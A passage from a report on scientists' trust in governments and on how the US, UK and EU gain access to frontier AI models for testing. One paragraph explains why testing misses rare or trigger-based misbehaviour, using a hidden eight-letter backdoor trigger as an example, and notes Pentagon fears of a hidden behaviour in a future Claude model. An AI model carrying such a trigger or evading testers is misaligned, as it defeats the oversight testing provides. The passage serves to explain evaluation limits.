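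A harder problem is that some of the changes began before the China Initiative. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used academics' online CVs and publication records to follow people whose names suggested Chinese ethnicity. After 2016, ethnic Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and those who did were 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Ethnic Chinese researchers in the United States became 8 to 11% less productive. Many of these effects began around 2016, two years before the Initiative, when Donald Trump was campaigning for president and describing China as an enemy.

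Flynn and colleagues conclude that people were reacting to perceived hostility more than to any particular policy. They found effects on ethnic Chinese scientists from third countries, on scientists with no professional ties to China, and on people who were probably born in America. Applications and enrolments of Chinese graduate students fell further in Republican-leaning states, although the Justice Department operates nationwide. Student-visa refusals don't seem to have risen. Many of the missing students went to other English-speaking countries, which weakens the idea that China's own universities had simply become more attractive.

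Scientists were also arrested before 2018. Prosecutors charged Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist, in 2014 and Xiaoxing Xi, a Temple University physicist, in 2015, and dropped both cases within months. Chinese-American scientists knew these cases well, so the initiative may have confirmed a fear they already had.

This doesn't rule out harm from the China Initiative. Jia and colleagues compare life scientists by their past co-authors and find that the groups diverged clearly, but only after 2018. Flynn and colleagues compare people by ethnicity across all the sciences, so both results can be right. Suspicion of Chinese people in general could have begun to put off students in 2016, and the letters and arrests of 2018 could then have affected established scientists with Chinese partners. If so, the government's actions account for much of the damage to collaboration and grants, and a smaller,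 unknown part of the damage to recruitment.

Whatever its cause, scientists' caution continued after the China Initiative ended. Jia and colleagues noted that funding agencies were still investigating researchers after that point. *Pandora's Box* recounts that in 2024 the NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that the government's measures had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian immigrant researchers, and said that the agency was working with universities to repair relations. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which had worked with the NIH on the statement, welcomed it, but other scientists doubted that it would change much.

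### Visas, frogs and a programme that might return

Members of Congress have tried to bring the China Initiative back. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to re-establish it under another name, but the Senate never voted on it. Supporters argue that Chinese theft has not stopped and that ending the programme sent the wrong signal. In 2025 House members tried again by adding language to the Justice Department's budget, but negotiators left that language out of the final version in January 2026.

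Since 2025 the government has relied more on visas. That May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. By January 2026 the State Department had revoked about 8,000 student visas across all nationalities. Officials said most of the students had broken the law or overstayed, and some had supported terrorism. But in August 2025 President Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. These conflicting signals would make it hard for a student to judge how safe it is to come.

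Revoking a visa takes much less proof than a prosecution. No jury hears the case, and the student may have to leave before anyone has examined the reasons. The cases against Hu and Chen failed because the government had to defend them in court, but many students who lose a visa never get a court hearing.

Kseniia Petrova, a Russian biologist at Harvard Medical School, faced both visa action and prosecution after she landed in Boston from France in February 2025 with undeclared frog embryos for her laboratory. Officials cancelled her visa and sent her to an immigration jail in Louisiana, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported, and prosecutors later charged her with smuggling. She spent about four months in custody. Her lawyers said the usual penalty for undeclared samples was a fine, and she argued that the administration had singled her out, according to The Straits Times' *US moves to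 drop smuggling charges against Harvard scientist* (2026).

On 3 November 2026 prosecutors asked the court to dismiss the case and bar them from bringing the same charges again (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *US prosecutors seek to drop case against Harvard Medical School researcher*, 2026). They cited the office's "priorities and resources", and a judge agreed the next day. Meduza (2026) reported that Petrova, who openly opposes Russia's war on Ukraine, is seeking asylum in the United States. She still wants to live in the country that jailed her, perhaps because returning to Russia would be worse.

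Not every recent case has failed. The Justice Department charged three Chinese scholars from a University of Michigan laboratory with conspiring to smuggle biological materials, and a visitor from Wuhan who had been bringing such materials in for her research pleaded no contest, according to department announcements listed in *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy* (2026). Import rules exist because some biological material is dangerous, and inspectors can fairly target a laboratory that ignores them.

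The visa campaign's effect on scientists' willingness to cooperate will be hard to measure because the administration also cut research funding heavily in the same months. In a Nature poll in March 2025, three-quarters of the roughly 1,600 scientists who responded were considering leaving the country. Those respondents chose to take part, and most of them were not reacting to visa cases. Still, comparing Chinese scientists with others may not isolate the campaign's effect, because both groups now have reasons to leave.

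### What is known about AI researchers

Very little of this evidence is about AI researchers. Xie and colleagues grouped engineering with computer science and found that academics in those fields were more likely than others to be afraid and to think of avoiding federal grants. The number of academics in those fields who moved to China rose from 196 in 2018 to 298 in 2021. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a centre for computer vision and learning at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced in 2019 that he would return to China, and went on to run Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. An article that circulated widely on Chinese social media thanked Trump for sending him home.

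*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examined 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at American universities and found that about half had taken up their posts since 2018. The paper treats this as a sign of damage, on the assumption that older professors must have left. But the data cover only current professors, so they can't show who left, and the result could as easily come from universities hiring many young computer scientists, including many Chinese ones, during a boom.

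The effect on staff at AI companies is even harder to judge, because they don't apply for federal grants. Their nationality may matter more in future if officials restrict who can take part in testing advanced models. Flynn and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sim and Hong, which found that tensions with China had led highly skilled Chinese immigrants in American companies to work harder. Frightened employees may therefore work longer hours, which a count of resignations would not show.

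## Can lasting changes in trust be traced to single incidents?

People point to a date for each episode from the 56-bit key to the China Initiative, but in several of them the change that supposedly followed had begun earlier or soon faded. Psychologists have studied the simpler problem of how much one piece of news changes people's trust in an organisation, and what the organisation can do about it afterwards.

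### Why bad news counts for more

The best-known answer is the asymmetry principle, which holds that trust is easier to destroy than to create. The psychologist Paul Slovic set it out in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993). He and his colleagues gave about 100 people 45 statements about a nuclear power plant, some flattering and some damaging, and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in the managers. On a scale where 7 is the largest possible change, people said on average that bad news would lower their trust by 4.73 points and good news would raise it by 3.07 (Eiser and White, *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, 2006).

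Falsified records and drunken staff damaged trust the most. A serious accident that the staff brought under control damaged it far less, so people minded deceit and recklessness more than misfortune. News that a local board had the power to close the plant reassured people the most.

Slovic argues that trust is easier to lose than to gain because bad events are distinct and visible, while good ones, such as a power station running safely, go unreported and are hard to notice. This asymmetry can also be reasonable. Suppose an honest agency appears to break its word 1% of the time, by mistake, and a dishonest one 10% of the time. One apparent breach then multiplies the odds that the agency is dishonest by 10. One kept promise divides those odds by only 1.1 (99% over 90%), because dishonest agencies also keep most of their promises. It would take about 24 kept promises to offset one breach,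 since 1.1 to the power of 24 is roughly 10.

Slovic's participants predicted in a single sitting how they would react to imaginary events, so the study can't show whether trust really returns slowly. Its choice of a nuclear plant may also have skewed the results. Eiser and White describe an experiment that attached the same six good and six bad events to either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people liked better. Bad news outweighed good for the nuclear industry, but the reverse was true for the pharmaceutical industry.

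*New Information and Social Trust* (2002), based on two surveys about nuclear power and food, also found that the effect of news on trust depended on people's initial trust as well as on whether the news was good or bad. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, similarly found that people already inclined to accept genetically modified food reacted less to bad news about it.

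Eiser and two colleagues happened to send out a questionnaire on nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and they surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's attitudes before the accident still predicted their later attitudes very well.

Trust can also come back faster than Slovic's principle suggests. In the late 1990s British newspapers ran many alarming stories about modified crops, soon after the government admitted that "mad cow disease" might have infected people. James and Marks (2006), in *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, used European surveys to track confidence in the companies, universities and officials responsible for biotechnology. Confidence fell from 40% in 1996 to 34% in 1999, then rose to 50% in 2002. Later field studies did not confirm one of the main scares, about harm to butterflies, and press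 coverage became less hostile, so this may show only that trust recovers when the feared harm doesn't happen.

In July 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. The Taliban then used the story in propaganda against vaccines. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, compared children of different ages across districts. In districts with strong electoral support for Islamist parties, vaccination rates fell by between 23% and 39% relative to districts with weaker support. A single deliberate deception changed what parents did, but it did more harm where Islamist parties were already popular, and the Taliban were ready to use the news.

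### What apologies and reforms repair

Experiments on repairing trust distinguish between incompetence and bad faith, as the NIST and NSA cases did. For *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed 200 students a filmed job interview with an accountant. The recruiter had heard that she once filed a tax return that understated a client's income. In one version she hadn't known the rules, and in the other she had done it on purpose. She either apologised or denied it. Apology generally repaired trust better when the charge was ignorance, and denial when the charge was dishonesty.

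Kim and colleagues attribute this to what people think a single act reveals about someone. Good accountants sometimes make mistakes, so admitting one does little damage to trust, and a promise to improve is believable. Most people think that only a dishonest accountant would cheat, so a confession convinces them that the accountant is dishonest. Later honest behaviour does little to restore trust, because cheats are honest much of the time.

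In a second experiment, with 444 students, an official ruling then cleared the accountant or found her guilty. Students punished a denial that turned out to be false. But when the offence was deliberate, the liar did only slightly worse on most measures than someone who had confessed at once. An agency accused of bad faith therefore has little to gain from confessing, even if it expects the truth to come out.

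The NSA mostly avoided confession and flat denial over the backdoored random-number generator, partly because secrecy left it little choice. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (2007), by Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, compared silence with apology and denial and found it a poor response. Silence leaves the suspicion of guilt standing, as an apology does, and gives no more sign than a denial that anything will change.

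None of these responses fully restored the students' trust. Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger (2022), in *How Can It Be Made Right Again?*, count any rise from the low point as repair, and reserve "complete repair" for a return to the level before the breach. Later good conduct may not close the gap either. Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025), in *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, showed 204 Swiss employees a similar interview about a lapse of competence, then gave them good news about the candidate. The news raised trust whether she had apologised or denied the charge, so she remained less trusted if she had denied it.

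Actions can restore trust where words don't, but they run into the same difficulty. Dirks, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression*, tested penance, where the offender accepts a penalty, and regulation, where new controls bind the offender. Both helped to the extent that people saw them as signs of repentance, which people did more readily after a lapse of competence than after a lapse of integrity.

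Most of these experiments asked students to judge a stranger within an hour or so, which is very different from a cryptographer judging an agency over 40 years. Research on organisations partly addresses this difference. In their review, *Repairing trust in organizations and institutions* (2015), Bachmann, Gillespie and Priem conclude that no single remedy is enough. New rules work better when an organisation adopts them voluntarily, and rules alone don't repair a breach of integrity. After a bribery scandal, the German company Siemens paid more than €1 billion in fines, lost its chief executive and chairman, and promised $100 million to groups fighting corruption. Its strict new rules reassured outsiders but frustrated employees.

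NIST's recovery after 2013 fits these findings well. Cryptographers mainly thought it had lacked expertise, and no court had forced it to reform. In one of Eiser and White's experiments, a good policy raised trust about twice as much as a single good event (1.69 points against 0.83 on a three-point scale), which may explain why NIST's written procedures helped. The NIH director's 2024 statement about the "difficult climate" for Asian American researchers was closer to a single event than to a policy.

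NIST's contests also let cryptographers eliminate a cipher by breaking it, similar to how the local board could close the power station. The NSA offered no such power to delegates at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), who had to decide whether to accept its ciphers without a full explanation.

### Seven incidents side by side

| Incident | Who was hit | What had built up before | Change in attitude | Change in behaviour | Repair | How long the effect lasted |
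|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats over cryptography papers and patents, 1977–80 | Academic cryptographers | Dispute over the 56-bit key | No survey | Little withdrawal; a leading critic applied for NSA money | NSA director met critics; voluntary review of papers | A few years |
| Clipper chip, 1993–94 | Cryptographers, equipment makers | The 1970s disputes | 2 of 320 public comments favourable | Few people bought the chips | Open contest for the next cipher | About four years for NIST |
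| Proof of the NSA backdoor, 2013 | Cryptographers | Published warnings from 2007 | Angry letters; no survey | Strong turnout for NIST's next contest; resistance to NSA ciphers | NIST reformed; the NSA explained little | NIST about two years, NSA at least four |
| Snowden's surveillance documents, 2013 | The public, including mathematicians and hackers | Prosecutions of hackers; little for mathematicians | No survey with an earlier baseline | A few refusals; a hacker convention's "time-out" | Congress ended bulk collection of phone records | Hackers about two years; mathematicians, little visible effect |
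| Project Maven, 2018 | Google staff | Little on record | No earlier survey; 24% of AI specialists negative in 2020 | Mass letter, at least 12 resignations | Google left the project and made a weapons pledge | Until Google dropped the pledge in 2025 |
| China Initiative, 2018–22 | Scientists of Chinese descent or with Chinese co-authors | Failed prosecutions; political hostility from 2016 | About half afraid in 2021; no earlier survey | Less federal money, fewer papers | Programme closed in 2022 | At least three years |
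| Exclusion of Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic and its customers | Months of argument over two banned uses | No survey of researchers | Testing and cyber-defence work went on | Court order; exception for the NSA | Too early to tell |

The attitude column has the weakest evidence. Nobody seems to have questioned the same people before and after any of these incidents, as Eiser did by accident with Chernobyl. Nearly all the evidence about causes therefore has to come from behaviour and from comparing groups.

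### Cause, confirmation or occasion

If a single incident changed researchers' trust, the change should begin around the time of the incident and also appear among people with no earlier grievance. The China Initiative is the best-measured example. American life scientists with Chinese co-authors fell behind comparable colleagues only after 2018, and not just at universities with known investigations. But the initiative was hardly a single incident, since letters to universities, arrests and dismissals came over several years, and nobody can say which mattered most.

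The backdoor is a clearer case because it became public twice. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers presented the possible backdoor, and cryptographers went on working with the government much as before. In 2013 leaked memos indicated that the NSA had meant to weaken standards, and within four years experts from friendly countries were resisting its ciphers. The mathematics had not changed, but the memos brought evidence of intent and far more publicity, and their effects are hard to separate. Either way, this is strong evidence that the 2013 disclosures damaged cooperation with the NSA and did more than remind people of an old worry.

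An incident that merely confirms the critics' view can still shock people who had been ignoring them. In the illustration above, one breach would raise a person's estimate of the chance that the agency was dishonest from 5% to 34%, or from 90% to 99%. In 2013, a long-standing critic such as Daniel Bernstein had little trust left to lose, while Matthew Green's colleagues, who had dismissed talk of backdoors as conspiracy theory, had much more.

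In another part of the China case, the arrests seem more likely to have confirmed existing distrust than to have created it. Fewer ethnic Chinese students were starting American doctorates from about 2016, before the programme existed, and two earlier prosecutions had already collapsed. The arrests probably gave students abroad another reason to stay away when the political climate had already discouraged them. Prior attitudes also affect how people interpret the same facts, as the comparison of nuclear and drug companies showed. A scientist who already felt unwelcome could see one bad prosecution as policy, while a colleague who had not felt that way might blame a careless agent.

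Project Maven mainly fits the third reading, in which an incident gives an organised minority an occasion to act. Only a small share of Google's staff signed the letter, and the best-known survey of AI specialists found no majority against Pentagon work. The objectors were sincere, and they may well have held their views before they learned of the drone video work. The contract gave them something specific to demand from an employer that needed them. Google then kept its weapons pledge for as long as it suited the company, so its decision to drop the pledge in 2025 is poor evidence that staff had come to trust the Pentagon.

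An incident isn't enough to cause lasting change unless critics also have leverage. After the 2013 NSA scandal, which was more serious than Maven, Alexander Beilinson and Tom Leinster used the mathematicians' own journal to argue for a break with the agency. The American Mathematical Society could ignore them because few members threatened to leave. The Taliban had both an incident to exploit and an audience, which helps explain why vaccination rates fell further where Islamist parties were strong.

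Groups that read the same Snowden documents reacted differently, which suggests that a scandal does not always destroy trust. Cryptographers resisted the NSA's ciphers for years, hackers kept officials at a distance for a while, and mathematicians mostly carried on as before. The differences could reflect how close each group was to the harm, or the mathematicians' dependence on the agency for jobs.

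The same cryptographers returned to NIST quickly but went on resisting the NSA, although NIST had published the standard. Because the comparison involves the same people, their own circumstances can't explain the difference. It probably came from NIST's apparent good faith, its reforms, and the fact that nobody else could run a worldwide contest.

### When the effect lasted

Two effects stand out as lasting and reasonably well documented: cryptographers' refusal to take the NSA's word, and the caution of scientists with ties to China. Both followed incidents that harmed the researchers' own work or careers. Mathematicians who objected to the NSA's collection of phone records had been harmed no more than other citizens, and their protest led to few visible changes in behaviour. But personal harm doesn't always cause lasting distrust. The government threatened cryptographers with prison in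 1977 and 1978, yet within a few years some of them were sending it their papers, after it had withdrawn the secrecy orders and the NSA's director had come to argue his case in person.

Intent mattered too, as far as researchers could judge it. The NSA's deliberate weakening of a standard did more lasting harm to trust than NIST's failure to notice. Intent is less clear in the China cases, because prosecutors may have believed every charge they brought. But scientists saw the government keep pursuing people after the evidence had weakened, and many concluded that it was targeting them.

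Nobody publicly took responsibility for either breach in a way that might have signalled repentance. There is no public record of anyone at the NSA losing a job over the generator. The official who closed the China Initiative conceded that it had eroded trust but defended the motives behind it. NIST accepted outside scrutiny, and its relations with cryptographers recovered. This pattern fits the trust-repair experiments, but the effect of an agency's response is hard to separate from the effect of its intent, because an agency that acted deliberately usually has more reason to keep quiet.

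Researchers showed their distrust openly only where they could leave. ISO's delegates could reject the NSA's ciphers because good alternatives existed. Google's engineers could credibly threaten to quit in 2018, but much less so in 2026. Most scientists of Chinese descent stayed in the United States, and many had no good substitute for federal grants, so out of fear they dropped collaborators and chose safer topics. Where researchers can't leave, an agency may see steady cooperation and not notice their distrust.

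Two lasting cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, particularly because the conditions occurred together. The choice of cases also exaggerates the effect of incidents, because people remember the ones that caused trouble. The 2007 warning about the generator is remembered only because of what happened six years later, and there may be dozens of similar episodes that researchers shrugged off.

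On some points there is too little evidence to choose between the readings. The NSA doesn't publish the number of people who apply to it, so a modest but lasting fall in mathematicians' willingness to join could have gone unnoticed. No survey from before 2018 shows whether Maven changed engineers' views or only revealed views they already held. The exclusion of Anthropic is less than a year old. Its staff were still working with government testers in the weeks after the break, but they had strong reasons to do so whatever they thought of the Pentagon. Nobody has asked researchers at the other laboratories whether they are now more hesitant to refuse a government request.

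## How do governments get access to frontier models for safety testing?

Governments that want to test an unreleased AI model need either the company's consent or a law that compels access. The United States and Britain rely mainly on consent. The European Union can demand access, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. The American system became harder to call voluntary in June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models ten days after President Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement.

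### The agreements with CAISI

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements let NIST examine each company's major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they did not provide for public reporting on the tests and left out some leading developers.

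Both companies later renegotiated their terms to match CAISI's new instructions, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. By then CAISI had finished more than 40 pre-release evaluations, some of them of models that were still unreleased, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. That is about two a month since the first agreements. The count doesn't show how long CAISI had each model, what kind of access it got, or how often a company changed a model because of the results.

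OpenAI has acted on CAISI's findings at least once. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a program that uses a computer on the user's behalf, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. The product was already on sale, so OpenAI's own checks had missed the flaws.

The group that carries out CAISI's tests, Testing Risks of AI for National Security, borrows experts from several departments and from the NSA, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The NSA was therefore already involved before June 2026, but a civilian body ran the group. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that officials were not blocking releases under these agreements, although a review could affect how and when a model came out.

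### What "access" can mean

Tim Kosiba of the NSA said the agency wanted access to "all the models" but didn't say what kind of access. DiMolfetta points out that the NSA could use a model through a service the company controls, run a version on government computers, or receive one to test the security of classified networks. It also matters whether the company removes the model's safeguards and whether it hands over the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company.

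| What the company provides | What a tester can learn | What a tester could take |
|---|---|---|
| An account on the company's own service | How the model behaves with the protections that the public will meet | A record of its answers |
| A version with safeguards removed | What the model could do for someone who got past the protections | Answers the company would refuse to give the public, such as working attack code |
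| A copy in a government environment | The same, but without showing the company the questions | A working tool, for as long as the copy stays |
| The weights | How the model behaves after retraining, and what happens inside it as it answers | The whole product, which the tester can copy and alter |

A company-run service is the safest arrangement for the company, which can see everything testers do and close their account. But if the NSA ran a secret hacking test on such a service, it would reveal to the company, and to anyone who had broken into the company's systems, which abilities worry the agency. The company might also train its next model on the test questions, even by accident, which would make the test useless. An intelligence agency therefore has good reason to want a copy of the model on its own computers.

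Safeguards make test results harder to interpret because a model that refuses to write an attack may or may not be able to write it. Testers need a version that doesn't refuse to find out what the model can do, and the version the public will use to find out whether the public will be safe. Testing only one version can lead them to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

Asking questions is also a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 conversations, a tester needs about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If someone has trained the model to misbehave only when it reads a particular string of eight random letters, trying all 26^8 (about 209 billion) strings at a thousand a second would take more than six years. A tester with the model's weights can look inside it for signs of such a trigger, although no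 method finds them reliably. The Pentagon has stated a similar fear, that Anthropic might hide something in a future Claude model.

Handing over weights is nearly irreversible, because a company can't check that nobody kept a copy. The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive details of models on government systems would give hackers an attractive target.

A Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), would make the fullest kind of access compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA's AI Security Center a model's weights, and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before release. Those that failed to comply within a week of being notified would face a penalty of at least $100,000 a day. The bill would also set up a risk board at NIST with outside experts, whom the Commerce Secretary would sponsor for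 Top Secret clearance. Current arrangements are voluntary and much vaguer.

### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order that asked for up to 90 days of access to frontier models before release. Trump rejected it hours before the planned signing, saying he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the change "a game changer" because laboratories could now comply without delaying their releases.

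The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a process that should work like this:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking, and a threshold above which a model needs special attention.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building passes that threshold.
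3. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The purpose is to let them strengthen the security of critical infrastructure before the model spreads.

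Under the order, the 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days, and the order sets no length for the partners' stage.

NIST has a smaller role under the order than in the CAISI agreements. The three lead agencies consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, and other offices about the whole process, but the NSA director does not have to consult NIST before designating a model. The order covers only hacking ability, whereas CAISI also tests whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons.

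Developers can decline to hand over a model but can't prevent the designation. As Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, wrote, "You can't decline the label." Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* adds that developers may never learn the result, because agencies share assessments only "as appropriate". The NSA can hardly test an unreleased model without access to it, so an unwanted designation would mostly affect models already in use or ones the government had seen some other way.

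The order states that its testing section does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue under it. Nor could a developer enforce the order's promised protections for confidential material and intellectual property, unless a separate contract made them binding.

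### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to write a framework setting the terms of access. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the framework with staff from those companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and told them the public would not see it.

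Outsiders know of the contents from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered model must be closed-source, "state-of-the-art" and a risk to national security, with no clear definition of the last two. During the 30 days, the model would sit in a high-security environment where few employees could use it and detailed logs would record who did. Those terms would make most sense if the government held a copy of the model rather than logging in to a company's service. Officials also asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. That makes the results more relevant to what the public will use, but it leaves less time to fix any problems testers find.

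The framework does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes an administration trying to contain security risks without slowing American companies in the race with China, and notes that open models still trailed the best American closed ones. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and a lobbyist told Axios that a voluntary American scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for them (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Testers can also download a released open model without the Chinese company's permission. But a developer can't take an open model back after release, so testing before release would be more useful for open models than for closed ones if the gap in ability narrowed. The administration has since considered including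 open models, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*.

Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document will change with the technology. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that a published hacking benchmark could help attackers improve their own systems. This security argument is much stronger for the benchmark than for the terms of access. Neil Chilson, Koopman's colleague, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

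Secrecy may also reduce participation. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that officials didn't brief may stay out because they know too little about the scheme (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026).

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents in September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says the group wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on. On 30 October the government told the group that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from release. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the official list of those records includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. One of the three exemptions the government claimed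 for the framework protects classified information. This seems to conflict with what a White House official said in August when asked about publishing the framework, which was that officials didn't have to "broadcast" things just because they were unclassified.

Kosiba's remarks in late August did not establish that the programme was fully running or that any company had supplied a model through it.

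### The reported order to CAISI

CAISI used to publish some of its results, particularly on Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and on 1 May 2026 it published an evaluation of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the unit because of growing national security concerns. CAISI had reportedly been told to stop publishing its findings.

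Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let publication continue as far as possible. In his letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he backed the NSA's role and praised its expertise, but objected that outside researchers build on CAISI's results and that businesses use them to avoid unsafe Chinese systems. Because he supported the administration's security aims, his complaint is better evidence of concern about the instruction than one from the administration's usual critics would be. It is not evidence that the instruction exists, since Budd relied on the newspaper's account.

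### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, a model with advanced hacking abilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed both models under export controls. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for everyone, probably because a public service can't reliably tell who is foreign. It then worked with the government on stronger security, and both models were available again on 1 July, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

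The government had a reason to act quickly, because a company can't undo attacks that happen while officials deliberate. It also already had the power to control exports, whereas the framework did not yet exist.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was doing so at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" for users and said the company was working to make the model generally available. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI accepted the limit as the best way to reach a wider release but did not want it to become the "long-term default". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI launched the model the next day.

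Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). It was the third large laboratory to cooperate in six weeks, and all three did so before the evaluation framework was ready.

### Does this amount to licensing?

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission to release a product. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the United States now effectively has one, because the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's limited launch and the secret framework together leave companies needing approval. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June. The Center is on the left and the Foundation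 on the right, so dislike of Trump can't fully explain the argument. Conner wrote both the Center's article and the one in the legal publication Lawfare, though, so those two represent one person's view.

The administration can point out that the executive order forbids what its critics describe and that the Commerce Department used a separate law. Because Fable 5 was already on sale, the department's action against Anthropic was closer to a product recall than a licence. OpenAI agreed to its limited launch. Companies with less advanced models still release them without asking anyone. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects mainly to one president holding this power without rules from Congress.

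The consequences of refusing matter most, but nobody has seen them, because none of the three laboratories is known to have released a leading model against the government's request. Still, Anthropic's case showed that the government had a way to take a model off the market, and OpenAI limited its release exactly two weeks later. Conner takes this as proof that OpenAI had noticed. It probably had, though it could also have agreed because the hacking risk was real or because it preferred a short delay to a quarrel. The order's terms are voluntary, but that word poorly describes the choice OpenAI faced in late June.

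A formal licence would in some ways be easier on companies, since licensing laws usually set public criteria and let rejected applicants appeal. Developers of covered models have no public criteria to consult, and the order gives them no right of appeal.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the government's science and technology department and cannot require companies to provide their models, so it relies on agreements with them. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published reports on both. The British institute's much larger budget may make it more useful than CAISI to a company that wants its model tested well.

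The NSA's counterparts in Britain said they had access to Mythos through the institute, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). So the company dealt with a civilian institute rather than directly with the intelligence agencies. It is unclear whether the new American framework allows this kind of sharing, because nobody outside the briefings knows if a foreign government can be a "trusted partner".

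The European Commission gets its powers from a law, the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can first ask a company for documents. If those leave doubts about compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must then provide access through its online service or by other technical means, including source code. That provision doesn't mention weights, but other technical means might include them.

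A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It holds this power openly, while critics accuse the White House of taking a similar one.

The EU AI Act does less for testing before release. It excludes research, testing and development work on a model that isn't yet on the market, so a company can probably keep an internal model away from the Commission for some time. But developers must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the Act's test for systemic risk. The Act presumes a model meets that test if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Unlike the American framework, it covers open-weight models of that size.

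| | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 | UK AI Security Institute | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
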